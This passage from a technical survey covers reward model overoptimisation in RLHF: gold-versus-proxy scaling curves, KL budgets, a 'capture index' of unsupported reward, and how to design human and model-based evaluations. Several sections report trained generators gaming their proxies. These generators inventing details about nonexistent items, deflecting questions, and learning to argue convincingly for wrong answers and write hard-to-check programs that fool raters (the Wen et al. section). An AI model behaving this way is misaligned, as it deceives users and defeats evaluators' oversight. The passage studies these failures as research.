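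Bai and colleagues found approximately straight lines on this axis in their training runs. Gao and colleagues saw proxy score curves become roughly straight after an early bend, but they found no formula that predicted the proxy scores well and had more success modeling the gold scores.

Runs with different random seeds reach a given KL divergence at different steps, which complicates averaging. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, grouped the measurements from eight seeds by KL divergence and plotted the mean and standard deviation of gold reward in each group.

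### The fitted curves and their peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),$$

the first for reinforcement learning and the second for best-of-n. Each has its own values of $a$ and $b$. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast the proxy's errors use up the gain.

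To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative to zero:

$$a-b\log d-b=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*)=b\,d^*.$$

With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, the peak lies at $d^*=e^{1.5}=4.48$. That is a KL divergence of about 20 nats, where the gold reward is $0.4\times4.48=1.79$. Other points on this curve are:

| KL divergence (nats) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 148 |
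|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 0.79 | 0 |

The top of the curve is broad. The gold reward is within 8 per cent of its maximum anywhere between 10 and 40 nats, so measurement noise can easily shift the apparent peak by a factor of two. A checkpoint somewhat before or after the true peak is therefore nearly as good as one at the peak. Training far beyond the peak lowers the gold reward substantially, and at 148 nats the generator is no better than when it started.

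For best-of-n, the same calculation gives $d^*=a/(2b)$ and a peak height of $a^2/(4b)$. One of the paper's captions gives $a/(2b)$ as the maximum gold score, but that is the position of the peak. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, the peak is at 6.25 nats with a gold reward of 1.25, and reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gold reward returns to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples, so in practice the number of samples needed limits how far best-of-n can lower the gold reward.

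Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and its predictions held up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. Its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training, but a version without this defect extrapolated worse.

Later results also leave the curve's exact shape open, so its rise and fall is better established than the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning formula. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, applied that formula to DPO and two similar methods, none of which trains a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements of summaries in place of gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit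 about as well as the formula.

### What moves the peak

**Proxy size.** For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every proxy, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak is very sensitive to $b$. In the example above, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises its height from 1.79 to 3.09. A moderately better proxy can therefore allow much more training before the gold reward starts to fall.

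Training the proxy reward model on more preference comparisons raised gold scores and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the data barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

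A 6-billion-parameter generator started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although one might expect the larger generator to exploit the proxy sooner.

Two sizes is a small sample, and a more recent study found a different pattern in one of its settings. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained generators to write stories, using language models as judges to supply the preferences. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter generator peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run, around step 460. With judges that answered directly, larger generators simply reached higher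 gold ratings. The study used an online form of DPO and counted steps rather than nats, so it doesn't directly contradict the earlier result.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold reward at a given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the generator stop moving away from its initial policy earlier, so its effect on quality resembled early stopping. But it raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence, so a developer who plotted only the learned reward would think the penalty had helped. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

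Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the corresponding regularisation term in DPO and got the best gold ratings with the weakest setting. The peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on the Elo scale, which converts wins in pairwise comparisons into scores. If weaker regularisation mostly lets the generator move further in the same number of steps, we would expect this result from runs that had not yet passed their peak.

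### KL divergence as a measure of optimisation

Reinforcement learning reaches the same gold reward as best-of-n at a much larger KL divergence from the starting generator. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, each update starts from the result of the last one, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning therefore appears to improve and degrade the generator more slowly than best-of-n when gold reward is plotted against KL divergence.

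The underlying problem is that KL divergence counts every change in the generator, whether or not it affects the reward. Suppose a generator opens half its answers with "Sure" and learns to open all of them that way. If nothing else changes, its KL divergence from the original generator is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, although the quality of its answers is the same.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the learned reward can rise greatly at a tiny KL divergence from the starting generator. Suppose the starting generator writes some odd text with probability $10^{-9}$, and the learned reward wrongly scores that text at 1,000. A generator that writes it once in a thousand answers, and is otherwise unchanged, gains about 1 point of average reward. Its KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats, and its answers are no better. If the errors in the learned reward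 are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, such a gain can be arbitrarily large at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Current reward models probably don't fail in this way. Kwa and colleagues examined two of them and found scores that mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. Even so, their result is a reason not to treat a low KL divergence as proof that the reward is still trustworthy.

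For best-of-n, positions on the horizontal axis are approximate. Gao and colleagues computed the divergence as $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove is an upper bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In their example, a generator gives one of two answers with equal probability. Even if best-of-n always selects the better answer, the divergence is only 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 at $n=1000$. The formula is accurate when every possible answer is so unlikely that samples rarely repeat, as with long free-form text, but it can place points for short factual answers much too far to the right.

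The proxy score is a better axis than KL divergence for comparing optimisers, because both optimisers increase it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first but reached a higher gold peak. This comparison works only if both methods use the same proxy, because one point of reward can correspond to different changes in quality under different proxies. When the proxies differ, it is safer to use KL divergence as the axis and keep the optimiser the same.

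### How the best gain grows with preference data

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but their coefficients followed no clean trend with the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best possible gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons the proxy learns from and $K$ is the number of nats the generator may move.

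The formula comes from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. The gain then satisfies

$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The first limit comes from the KL budget. For any $t>0$, a generator that stays within $K$ nats of its start can gain at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the prompt, and provide no information about other answers. Even someone who could identify the best of those answers would gain little from adding more, because the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean,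 which grows slowly with $m$.

The KL budget should therefore grow with $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy they drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt, found the value of $n$ with the highest gold reward, and recorded that peak. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for a line in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1 per cent for a line in $M$.

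A line in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and slightly better when the labels for the smallest proxy included random errors. The experiments therefore show convincingly that returns to data diminish quickly, but give weaker support for the square root. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40 per cent. The gold scores also weren't normally distributed. In the four prompts the paper examines, they were skewed towards low values.

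None of these experiments involved training a generator. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues tested exponential reweighting, which gives each sampled answer a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta\hat r)$, where $\hat r$ is its proxy score. This approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Real policy-gradient training also makes changes that increase KL divergence without raising reward, so it may need a larger KL budget to reach the same gain. Aouad and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

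### How much of the gain the gold reward supports

The height and position of a peak don't show how much of the rise in learned reward was real. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly, using the economics term "rent" for learned reward that gold reward does not support.

Their generators and proxies come from three model families, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, and have 1 to 2 billion parameters. Two gold models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, each have 8 billion, and the gold reward is the average of their scores. The researchers put every reward model on a common scale by measuring its scores in standard deviations over the same set of answers. The share of the proxy gain that gold reward does not support is then

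$$\text{capture index}=1-\frac{\text{gain in gold reward}}{\text{gain in proxy reward}}.$$

If the proxy reward rises by 2.0 and the gold reward by 1.0, the index is 0.5. An index above 1 means that the gold reward has fallen. Wang and colleagues computed the index only when the proxy gain was at least 0.25, because dividing by a small gain makes it unstable.

The reinforcement-learning runs paired a Qwen or Llama generator with a Qwen or Llama proxy, with three seeds for each of the four combinations. OLMo appears only in the best-of-n experiments. Each run used policy gradient with a KL penalty for 600 steps. The final index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen generators and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama generators. In the first run with a Qwen generator and a Qwen proxy, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. Gold reward mostly levelled off instead of falling, which Wang and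 colleagues attribute to the KL penalty.

Some of the gap between proxy and gold gains would appear without any exploitation. The two proxies correlate with gold reward at about 0.71, so choosing answers that score one standard deviation higher on the proxy should raise gold reward by about 0.71 standard deviations, which corresponds to an index of 0.29. Best-of-n, which can only select from what the generator already writes, gave values between 0.24 and 0.37 at 4 nats. Reinforcement learning's final values are above this range. More training data reduced the index for best-of-n. With 64 samples, it averaged 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

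A decline from a peak also needs careful measurement, since the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to chance. In simulations where quality never fell, Wang and colleagues found that subtracting the final value from the raw maximum gave an average apparent loss of 0.09. Smoothing the curve first reduced this to 0.02.

#### What the generators learned to do

To find which behaviours contributed to the rent, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time from the generators' answers and rescored the edited text. Formatting accounted for 35 per cent of the rent when a Qwen generator trained on the Qwen proxy, but at most 4 per cent under the Llama proxy. Longer answers were associated with another 14 to 30 per cent, depending on the combination of generator and proxy. Together, all the edits and length explained at most half of the rent.

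Two further tests checked for false content. The first used 300 factual questions. The second used questions about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other items, where the honest response is to admit being unable to verify the item. A separate language model classified the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error.

| Generator | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
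|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reinforcement learning | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen trained on the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen trained on the Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before reinforcement learning | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama trained on the Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama trained on the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The generators invented details most of the time before reinforcement learning, and the Qwen proxy strengthened this tendency. The Llama proxy changed their behavior more, as generators trained on it stopped answering and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

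The proxies' scores help to explain the difference. Neither proxy could check facts, and they rewarded different kinds of answers. On answers from the starting generators, the Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above honest uncertainty. The Llama proxy gave invented details no advantage on the Qwen generator's answers, and after training it gave higher scores to deflection.

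The gold models penalised invented details, scoring them 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations below honest uncertainty. The gold curve still showed only a plateau, because the ordinary evaluation prompts rarely contain questions without an answer. A generator that answered 2 per cent of factual questions correctly would not have stood out on that plot. An evaluator who uses a gold model also needs prompts that test for the failures that matter.

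### Blind spots that the proxy and gold models share

The gap between proxy and gold reward is only part of the gap between proxy reward and what people want:

$$\text{proxy}-\text{human}=(\text{proxy}-\text{gold})+(\text{gold}-\text{human}).$$

The test measures only the first difference on the right. Suppose training makes answers longer, and the proxy reward rises by 2.0 while the gold reward rises by 1.5. If 0.6 of the gold gain is for padding that readers don't value, the true gain is 0.9. The measured gap between proxy and gold is 0.5, but the gap between proxy and true quality is 1.1. Gao and colleagues train the proxy on the gold model's labels, so it can learn a preference for padding directly from them. They name correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human judges.

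The test can also overstate the gap. If the gold model has quirks that neither the proxy nor people share, the test penalizes the proxy for lacking them. Understating the gap is the greater worry when the two models have a common origin, and there is experimental evidence that this happens.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy on the same preference data. On ordinary test pairs, the 25 reward models differed in accuracy by only about a percentage point. But when one reward model picked the best of several answers, others from the same pretraining run scored its choices much higher than models from other runs did, because they shared some of the errors that had led to those choices.

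Using a much larger gold model is a common response. Wolf and colleagues justify their gold model of 7 billion parameters by noting that their proxies have only 70 to 160 million. A larger model is often more accurate, but size doesn't make its errors independent of the proxy's. The effect that Eisenstein and colleagues found persisted in larger reward models. They also used a larger model from the same family as an evaluator, but because it was trained on the same preference data, they added a judge that had not been trained on those data.

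Bai and colleagues split a set of human comparisons in half and trained one preference model on each half. They used one model as the reward and the other to check it. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's score fell behind the reward. The models share no labels, but Eisenstein and colleagues argue that this design may understate overoptimization because both models start from the same pretraining.

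The study by Raychev and colleagues shows how much can depend on a gold model. Their gold model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit votes on stories. It agreed with 79 per cent of held-out votes, but those votes were on stories written by people, not by trained generators. It rated generators trained with direct-answer judges above those trained with reasoning judges in seven of eight comparisons, but it is itself a direct-answer judge from the same Qwen3 family. Another, larger Qwen3 model preferred the same side in 42 of 80 pairs of stories, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the generator's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line, which a gold model can't detect when it compares only two stories for one prompt at a time.

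Wang and colleagues took more precautions. They used two gold models from different families, which agree on 91 per cent of pairs. Judges from another family, Gemma, agree with the gold reward on 85 to 86 per cent, so the results are unlikely to reflect only one family's preferences. But as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, disagreement between judges can't expose an error that all of them make.

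A gold model also stops being an independent check once its scores are used in training. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues checked 2 per cent of the training answers with the gold models and heavily penalised those with too much rent. The capture index fell from 0.41 to 0.20. The Gemma judges, which were not used in training, preferred the new generator's answers to the starting generator's in 67.2 per cent of comparisons, against 66.6 per cent without the checks.

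## Using human judgement as the measure of quality

A gold reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, so an evaluator eventually has to collect ratings from people. These ratings cover only a few checkpoints and at most a few hundred texts from each, so how the evaluator distributes them determines whether the evaluation can detect a difference.

### Designing the rating task

Raters should see texts from the generator before reinforcement learning, from the final checkpoint and from a few checkpoints in between. Rating only the first and last can hide a rise and fall like the one in the gold-reward curves. Researchers should choose the checkpoints before seeing any ratings, because picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the gain. The same batch should include human-written texts and texts from a baseline with extra likelihood training, all in random order and without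 labels.

Raters can score each text separately or choose the better of two texts for the same prompt. A pairwise choice cancels out how strict the rater is and how hard the prompt is, but the result is only relative. Comparing every checkpoint with the same reference texts puts all the checkpoints on one scale. It also takes less work, since eight checkpoints need eight sets of comparisons with the reference texts, while comparing every pair of checkpoints takes 28. Separate scores are more useful for showing which aspect of the text changed.

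In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used both methods. They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, and labellers compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. For news articles, the models' summaries differed too much in length to compare fairly, so labellers scored each summary from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

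Several of the researchers' precautions are easy to copy. New labellers went through a paid trial in which they learned which summary the researchers preferred and why. Before reading a post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading the post. Most batches also included a comparison between the same two sources. A change in the win rate of that comparison over time would have meant that the labellers' standards were drifting.

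Even with this care, two labellers agreed on only 73 per cent of the comparisons in the main evaluation, where chance would give 50 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, would be $(0.73-0.50)/(1-0.50)=0.46$. The researchers agreed with one another at about the same rate, so carelessness is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Agreement was lowest, at about 65 per cent, when both summaries came from the same trained generator. Neighbouring checkpoints also produce similar texts, so raters will find them hard to tell apart.

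Random disagreement between labellers makes differences between generators look smaller than they are. Suppose one summary in each pair is truly better and each labeller independently picks it with probability $a$. Two labellers then agree with probability $a^2+(1-a)^2$, which equals 0.73 when $a$ is 0.84. At that accuracy, a generator that writes the better summary 70 per cent of the time would win only $0.84\times0.70+0.16\times0.30=64$ per cent of the comparisons. Taking the majority of three labels helps, and on part of the training data it raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

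### How many texts and how many raters

Shi and colleagues sampled 20 sentences from each method and asked 20 people per sentence whether it was real. The scores are the share of "real" votes. This report omits the maximum-likelihood score for film reviews.

| | Image captions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.205 | – |
| SeqGAN | 0.450 | 0.205 |
| LeakGAN | 0.543 | 0.385 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | 0.550 | 0.463 |
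| Real text | 0.725 | 0.698 |

On captions, inverse reinforcement learning comes first among the generators. But each method received 400 votes, so 0.550 is 220 votes and 0.543 is 217. The lead over LeakGAN is three votes. If all the votes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.550\times0.450}{400}+\frac{0.543\times0.457}{400}}=0.035,$$

which is five times the difference itself. For a true difference of 0.007 to reach two standard errors, each method would need about 40,000 independent votes.

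The votes are not independent, because 20 people judging the same sentence react to the same mistakes. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two people's votes on one sentence. With $n$ sentences, $m$ raters per sentence and an average score of $p$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

The paper doesn't give $\rho$. A value of 0.2 would be modest, yet it more than doubles the standard errors:

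| Difference | Size | Standard errors if votes are independent | Standard errors if $\rho=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqGAN over maximum likelihood, captions | 0.245 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning over SeqGAN, captions | 0.100 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning over LeakGAN, captions | 0.007 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning over LeakGAN, reviews | 0.078 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

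Only SeqGAN's lead over maximum likelihood would still be convincing.

It is better to add sentences than raters. If the same 400 votes covered 400 different sentences, with one rater for each, the formula gives a standard error of 0.035 for the difference between two methods, whatever the value of $\rho$. With 20 sentences, the standard error can't fall below 0.070 at $\rho=0.2$, even with an unlimited number of raters. Several people should judge the same sentences only in a small shared set, used to measure their agreement. Stiennon and colleagues did roughly this, giving most comparisons to a single labeller and drawing 10 to 20 per cent of each labeller's work from a shared pool.

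SeqGAN's own human test had the same weakness. Yu and colleagues mixed 20 real Chinese poems with 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from the maximum-likelihood baseline, and asked 70 experts on Chinese poetry which ones a person had written. Real poems scored 0.6011, SeqGAN 0.5356 and the baseline 0.4165, so SeqGAN closed 65 per cent of the gap between the baseline and real poems. If all 70 experts judged every poem and their votes were independent, SeqGAN's lead over the baseline would be 6.4 standard errors. If votes on the same poem had a correlation of $\rho=0.2$, the lead would be only 1.7 standard errors, because each source supplied just 20 poems. The gap between SeqGAN and real poems would then be 0.9 standard errors, so the paper's conclusion that SeqGAN performs comparably to real poems could reflect the small sample.

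Both tests also measure whether a text passes for human, which is not quite the same as whether it is good. A generator that copied dull sentences from its training data would score well on them.

### Rising rewards and falling ratings

Human ratings are most informative next to the reward that the generator trained on. Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, made this comparison for a generator that reads a passage, with an answer marked in it, and writes a question to fit the answer. After maximum-likelihood training, they fine-tuned it with REINFORCE on four kinds of reward, alone and in combination:

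- how well a question-answering system recovers the marked answer from the question (its F1 score, which measures word overlap)
- how probable the question is under a separate language model, measured by perplexity
- the probability that a fixed discriminator assigns to the question being real
- the same probability from a discriminator that keeps training alongside the generator.

Three workers rated 300 generated questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the passage and answer. They rated only two of the six fine-tuned generators. The middle columns show changes relative to the generator without fine-tuning, where a decrease in perplexity is an improvement.

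| Reward | Answering score | Perplexity | Questions that fool the discriminator (%) | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | – | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Language model | −3.7 | −13.4 | +1.5 | – | – |
| Question answering | +3.9 | +226 | +5.4 | – | – |
| Both of these | +2.0 | −16.3 | +2.9 | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Fixed discriminator | −2.1 | −9.4 | +2.5 | – | – |
| Adapting discriminator | −2.5 | −1.0 | +10.8 | – | – |
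| All | +1.3 | −6.2 | +10.0 | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Human-written questions | – | – | – | 4.67 | 4.72 |

The optimiser improved every reward it targeted, but people rated both fine-tuned generators below the generator they were fine-tuned from. The sample questions suggest why. For a passage about the founders of the United Methodist Church, the generator trained on the question-answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?", which directs the answering system to the right part of the passage but isn't a proper question. The generator trained on the language-model reward kept repeating a stock phrase.

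The automatic scores partly agreed with human ratings. Across all rated questions, the answering score correlated with relevance at 0.439, and the language-model score correlated with fluency at 0.355. The scores identified the worst questions but did not reliably separate good questions from mediocre ones. Hosking and Riedel therefore suggest using them to filter or rerank questions instead of training on them.

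The study doesn't show which reward lowered quality, because both rated generators were trained on a combination of rewards. It also has no ratings from partway through training, so quality could have risen before it fell.

In *Ask to Learn*, Scialom and Staiano (2019) found a less clear result with a reward designed to avoid this problem. Their generator was given a sentence and had to ask questions answered by the surrounding paragraph but not by that sentence. The reward was an answering model's confidence on the paragraph minus its confidence on the sentence. Training raised this difference by 5.9 points. On a five-point scale, human ratings of relevance rose from 2.54 to 2.65, and ratings of how much sense the questions made fell from 3.21 to 3.09. Three people rated 50 samples, so both changes are probably indistinguishable from noise.

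#### A reward that improved the ratings

*Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2020) reports a better result with one of its three rewards. The questions in this study require combining facts from several parts of a document. The fluency reward came from a language model, the relevance reward from a classifier, and the answerability reward from an answering model's confidence that it had found an answer. Six workers rated questions on 200 documents without knowing which generator had written which question. Each question received three ratings.

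| Reward | Gain in fluency / relevance / answerability reward | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerable (0–1) | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.98 | 2.77 | 0.67 | 11.8% |
| Fluency | +1.48 / +0.49 / +0.03 | 4.07 | 2.78 | 0.61 | 10.7% |
| Relevance | +1.06 / +0.61 / +0.04 | 4.24 | 2.83 | 0.70 | 4.4% |
| Answerability | +1.30 / +0.18 / +0.21 | 3.82 | 2.63 | 0.46 | 11.0% |
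| All three | +1.57 / +0.61 / +0.49 | 4.10 | 2.72 | 0.53 | 10.0% |

Training on the relevance reward improved all three human ratings, while training on the answerability reward made all three worse, including the rating for answerability. Training on all three rewards together raised the answerability reward by 0.49, more than twice the gain from training on that reward alone, but people found fewer of the questions answerable than before.

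The ratings for relevance and answerability leave out unreadable questions, so they understate the benefit of the relevance reward. If we count unreadable questions as unanswerable, 59 per cent of questions are answerable for the baseline, 67 per cent with the relevance reward and 41 per cent with the answerability reward.

Question length could confound the fluency rating, because the rating depends on the number of grammatical errors and a shorter question has less room for them. The baseline's questions were 1.44 times as long as human ones, and every reward shortened them. The relevance reward shortened them least, to 1.25 times the human length, but still got the best fluency rating, so length is unlikely to explain its lead.

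The more likely explanation is what each reward model had learned to recognise. Xie and colleagues trained the relevance classifier on real questions and three kinds of faulty ones: those about a different document, those naming something absent from the document, and those using the wrong name from the right document. The baseline generator often named things that weren't in the document, so the classifier penalised a mistake the generator actually made.

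The answering models in both studies were trained to find answers to questions written by people. This training does not teach a model to recognise a bad question, and a generator can raise the model's confidence without writing better questions. In the study by Xie and colleagues, 45 per cent of the questions from the answerability-trained generator asked "what year", compared with 11 per cent for the baseline. Many questions in the answering model's training data were about dates, which probably made it confident about them.

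The human ratings fit this explanation. The typical relevance reward was higher for questions people rated more relevant, but the typical answerability reward was low whether or not people could answer the question. An evaluator can check for such a flaw before training. The comparison between the two studies is looser because they used different data, generators and rating scales, and Hosking and Riedel had no classifier trained on deliberately faulty questions.

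### The first curve of human preference

These studies rated finished generators, but Stiennon and colleagues also measured how human preference changed as they optimised a generator more strongly against a learned reward. They trained a reward model on labellers' choices between summaries, then trained the generator on it using PPO with a KL penalty. At moderate optimisation strength, labellers preferred the summaries of a generator with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised generator ten times as large.

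The curve comes from a range of generators trained against an earlier reward model with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers compared samples from each generator with the reference summaries, so the points come from separate runs, not from checkpoints of one run. With light optimisation, people liked the summaries better. With more optimisation, human preference fell behind the reward model's prediction and then dropped, until higher reward went with lower preference. Later work found the same rise and fall with many more measurements, but it used gold reward models to measure quality instead of human judgements.

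The same study shows that a metric can stop tracking human judgement as the generator improves. ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, agreed with labellers on about 57 per cent of pairs from the supervised generators. On pairs from a generator trained on human feedback, agreement fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance level, while the learned reward model still agreed with labellers on 62 per cent. Checking a metric on the starting generator's texts is therefore not enough to justify using it on later checkpoints.

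The generators trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of their gain in human preference over supervised training for the models with 6.7 billion parameters. After adjusting for length, labellers still preferred the larger human-feedback generator's summaries to the references about 65 per cent of the time. This test is not fully independent of the reward model, because labellers trained to the same standard supplied both the preferences for the reward model and the final verdicts, so any taste they shared would count as quality in both.

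### When raters approve wrong answers

People can also make systematic errors, and a generator trained on a model of their approval may learn to exploit those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

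The question-answering reward came either from a model of human verdicts on such arguments or from a general model of chatbot users' preferences. In programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. After PPO training, 35 screened readers had three minutes per question, and 10 students experienced in Python had ten minutes per program. None of them knew whether an answer came from before or after training. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose:

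| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, readers did worse than chance. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

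Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the models were trained as before, and 71 to 90 per cent of them made more mistakes, depending on the setting, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. Training on actual correctness made the models more accurate and misled people far less, which points to the reward rather than PPO as the cause. But each setting has only one trained model, and testing more raters can't show how much the effect would vary between training runs.

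Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training set-up caused much of the effect. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage. Under these conditions, a generator can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time.

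They then repeated the experiment for the general reward with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original set-up. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

In a response published with the forum version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that shortened inputs are common in practice. They deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

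The critique argues convincingly that the result may not generalise, since a developer who gives the generator and the reward model the information they need may see real improvement instead. Its claim that the missing text fully explains the failure is weaker. When Chandna and colleagues went back to the shortened passages while keeping the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The change of model or the reasoning must therefore matter too.

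The critique does not undermine the human measurements either. Readers had three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which takes perhaps fifteen minutes to read. They approved many wrong answers, and approved more after the model was trained. Approval from hurried raters is therefore not enough when a task has checkable answers. Experts with no time limit should establish the correct answers to some items, so that the evaluator can report the share of wrong answers that raters approve at each checkpoint.

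### Language models as judges

Many evaluators now use a language model instead of people to compare texts. They can then afford thousands of comparisons, which reduces sampling error but not errors that the model makes consistently.

In the 2026 studies of gold rewards, agreement between judges ranged from near chance on the stories in Raychev and colleagues' study to about 85 per cent in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The judges were all models, so neither figure shows how often people would agree.

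When people judge the texts, the natural baseline for a reward model is how often those people agree with one another. On news summaries, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labellers 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.9 per cent between labellers. A model that agrees with a single labeller this often may be about as good a judge of those texts as another labeller.

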